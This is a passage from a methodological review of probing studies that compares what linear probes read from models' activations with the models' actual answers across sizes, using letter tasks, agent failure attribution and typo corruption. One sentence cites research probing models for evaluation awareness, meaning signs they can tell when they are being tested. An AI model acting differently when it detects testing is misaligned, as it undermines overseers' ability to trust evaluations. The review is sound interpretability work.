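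They then compared the probes with the models' behaviour. After three examples, the model's answer was the option it scored highest among those allowed, such as the 26 letters. The table shows how far the probe's accuracy exceeded the model's. A negative correlation means that the gap was smaller in larger models.

| Task | Gap in the three smallest models | Gap in the three largest | Correlation with size, log-odds scale |
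|---|---|---|---|
| Last letter | 42.4 points | 1.3 points | −0.31 |
| Most frequent letter | 13.5 | 7.6 | −0.31 |
| Word length | 23.7 | 3.9 | −0.65 |
| Letter at a given place | 2.9 | −0.4 | −0.30 |
| Letter before a given letter | 7.8 | 14.0 | +0.58 |
| Occurrences of a letter | 10.5 | 10.1 | +0.04 |
| Number of different letters | 13.9 | 14.8 | −0.28 |

The last-letter task is a real example of the ceiling problem. In the largest models, the probe was 99% to 100% accurate and behavioural accuracy had risen to about 98%. Behavioural accuracy in the smallest models can't have averaged more than 58%, since the probe couldn't exceed 100%, so it improved by at least 40 points. It is unclear whether the gap narrowed for any reason other than the ceiling. On the log-odds scale, the trend was too weak to meet the criterion that Acharya and colleagues had set in advance (p = 0.24), so they don't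 claim that it did. But with only 16 models, the test could easily have missed a real trend.

Among the other tasks, the gap narrowed for word length, widened for the letter before a given one, and hardly changed for the two counting tasks. None of these trends remained statistically significant after correction for the 21 tests the researchers ran. The widening gap is especially weak evidence because the probe beat the floor on that task in only half of the models. The gap also doesn't directly measure unused ability, since a probe learns from hundreds of labelled examples and the model sees three.

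A probe can easily exploit the design of a task, as the counting tasks show. A letter can occur three times only in a fairly long word, so word length helped predict the count in the original version. Probes beat the floor in only 2 of 16 models in that version, but in 14 after the researchers balanced the word lengths, the repeated letters and the letters in the questions.

Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, also complicates the comparison. Only the six Qwen3 and Phi-4 models were post-trained. They answered more accurately than the other ten (62% against 52%), but the sweep can't separate the effect of post-training from that of model family. Size and family are similarly hard to separate in the table, because OLMo-2 is the only family in both size groups.

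### A gap that seems to widen

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report the opposite of a closing gap. Their models read a transcript in which AI agents fail at a task, and must name the step with the earliest mistake that caused the failure. These are the results for Qwen2.5 on the shorter transcripts, which average nine steps:

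| Model | Best of three prompting methods | Probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8% | 36.5% | 12.7 points |
| 1.5B | 20.6% | 44.4% | 23.8 points |
| 7B | 14.3% | 47.6% | 33.3 points |

(The paper's text gives the best prompting score at 1.5B as 15.9%, but its results table has 20.6%.)

All these scores are multiples of 1/63, which implies a test set of 63 transcripts. From 0.5B to 7B, the probe therefore got seven more transcripts right, and prompting got six fewer. If the scores are independent, the gap widened by about 1.8 standard errors, which could be chance. On the longer transcripts, apparently 28 of them, the gaps were 14.3, 7.1 and 21.4 points, with no steady trend.

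The probe itself could also have learned much of the task. Zheng and colleagues trained it on labelled transcripts to separate the failing step from the others, so it might have used the step's number, the agent's role or wording that tends to accompany mistakes, even if the model had not identified the failure. Picking a step at random would be right about 11% of the time, but always picking the step number that fails most often might do much better. The paper reports neither that baseline nor a control with random labels. Zheng and colleagues also tested two vectors per layer, or 48 to 56 candidates per model, and did not describe a separate set of transcripts for choosing among them.

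Even a sound probe would not have located the fault here, because it reads the vector at the end of each step rather than the one at the answering position. The end-of-step vector contains nothing from later steps, so it can't reflect whether the agents recovered from the mistake.

In the same paper, the researchers tested an intervention they call grafting. They used labelled examples to find attention heads that often attend most to the failing step. On new transcripts, the intervention takes a vote among these heads and pushes the output towards the winning step. Accuracy was 38.1%, 33.3% and 30.2% in order of size, which was 13 to 16 percentage points higher than with the best prompt in each model. If the larger models held much more unused information in these heads, one would expect the improvement to grow with size.

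Five closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which the researchers could only prompt, scored 43% to 52% on the short transcripts, about the same as the probe on Qwen2.5-7B. So the falling prompting scores within Qwen2.5 don't reflect a general effect of scale.

### Typos and the depth of the damage

Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, report another trend within Qwen2.5. They corrupted prompts with errors such as typos and compared three ways of deciding which layer is responsible for a wrong answer:

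- *Sensitivity* is greatest where the vectors from the clean and corrupted prompts differ most.
- *Causality* is greatest where patching in the clean vectors most often restores the right answer.
- *Repair* is greatest where a small trained add-on to the layer helps most.

These are three measurements, not three kinds of failure, and they often identify different layers. In the two models where the main patching test worked reliably, layers with high sensitivity tended to have low causality.

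The size trend concerns only sensitivity. The researchers averaged the vectors over all positions in each layer and measured the difference between the two averages as one minus the cosine of the angle between them. They then divided the mean difference in the deepest third of the layers by that in the shallowest third. The ratio was 1.59 at 1.5B, 2.90 at 7B and 4.10 at 14B. In Llama, it rose from 2.08 at 1B to 5.29 at 8B.

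Vectors can differ without any loss of information, so a ratio that rises with model size does not show that diffuse loss gets worse with size. The ratio can also rise because the early layers differ less. In a test with three other kinds of typing error, Llama-3-8B's final vectors changed about five times as much as those of Phi-3.5, a smaller model, yet Llama kept 87% to 90% of its right answers and Phi only 60% to 72%. Averaging over positions also hides whether attention carried the right content to the answering position.

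Results from three model sizes are weak evidence of a trend, since three unrelated numbers would be in rising order one time in six. All six kinds of corruption gave the same order, but they were tested on the same three models, so these results are not independent.

Patching can't yet confirm the trend. As a check, Labiosa and colleagues patched in clean vectors at every layer, which should nearly always restore the right answer. It did so in 67% of cases for the 7B model and 85% for the 14B model, so only the 14B model passed their 80% threshold.

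### Layers, families and a sound sweep

The choice of layer can create a size trend by itself. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) probed seven Qwen2.5 models and found that the best layer was always 64% to 80% of the way through the network. Reading the last layer rather than the best one raised the error rate by 8.4 points at 0.5B but only 1.8 points at 72B. A sweep that read only last layers would therefore exaggerate how much better larger models encode the information.

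Comparing models at the same relative depth can also mislead. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) probed models for signs that they can tell when they are being tested. In Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the layer where these signs were easiest to read shifted from late in small models to early in large ones.

Better probe scores in larger models may also come from shortcuts. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes probes that rate language learners' proficiency from their writing. Scores generally rose with model size on texts like those the probes were trained on, but the probes did much worse on texts from other collections. A model with a good probe score also may not perform well on the task itself. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues compared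 32 open models and found that syntax probes failed to explain how well the models handled syntax.

Model family and post-training also matter. In *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) attributes differences in what probes can read about models' errors to architecture and training recipe. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) reports that small models and those without post-training often split the right answer's probability among several wordings. Large post-trained models concentrate it on one wording, but can put even more probability on a wrong answer. Scoring only the top token would count both errors as the same failure.

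A sound comparison of model sizes on the KEY1 task would use one model family with the same training data, tokenizer and post-training at every size, and preferably more than three sizes. The Pythia models come close, since they were trained on the same data in the same order, but they have no post-training. Every model should answer the same prompts, plus a second set with enough filler to bring that model's accuracy to about 50%. Without the second set, the largest model might have almost no failures to study, and the smallest might have almost no successes to compare with its failures.

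At each size, the researchers would use separate prompts to choose the probe's layer, then probe both apple's position and the answering position. In one run, they would raise attention to apple by the gap in attention between that model's successes and failures. In another, they would replace the late layers' outputs with neutral ones. If routing failures are the main limit on small models, raising attention should correct a large share of their errors and break few of their right answers, and the share of errors corrected should fall as size increases. None of the sweeps above changed attention weights at every size.

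### How large a model each test has reached

The more a test interferes with a model, the smaller the largest model tends to be. These are the largest in the studies discussed here:

| Kind of test | Largest model |
|---|---|
| Prompts alone | Closed models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, whose sizes are not public |
| Logit lens | Kimi K2, about 1 trillion parameters |
| Trained probes | Qwen2.5-72B |
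| Changes to late layers | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Changes to attention weights | Gemma-3-12B |

Outside researchers can't extend the lower rows to closed frontier models, because the companies provide text and sometimes token probabilities, but not activations or attention weights. When Zheng and colleagues prompted these models to find the failing step, the models succeeded 43% to 52% of the time. Only the developers could check whether a probe would find it more often.
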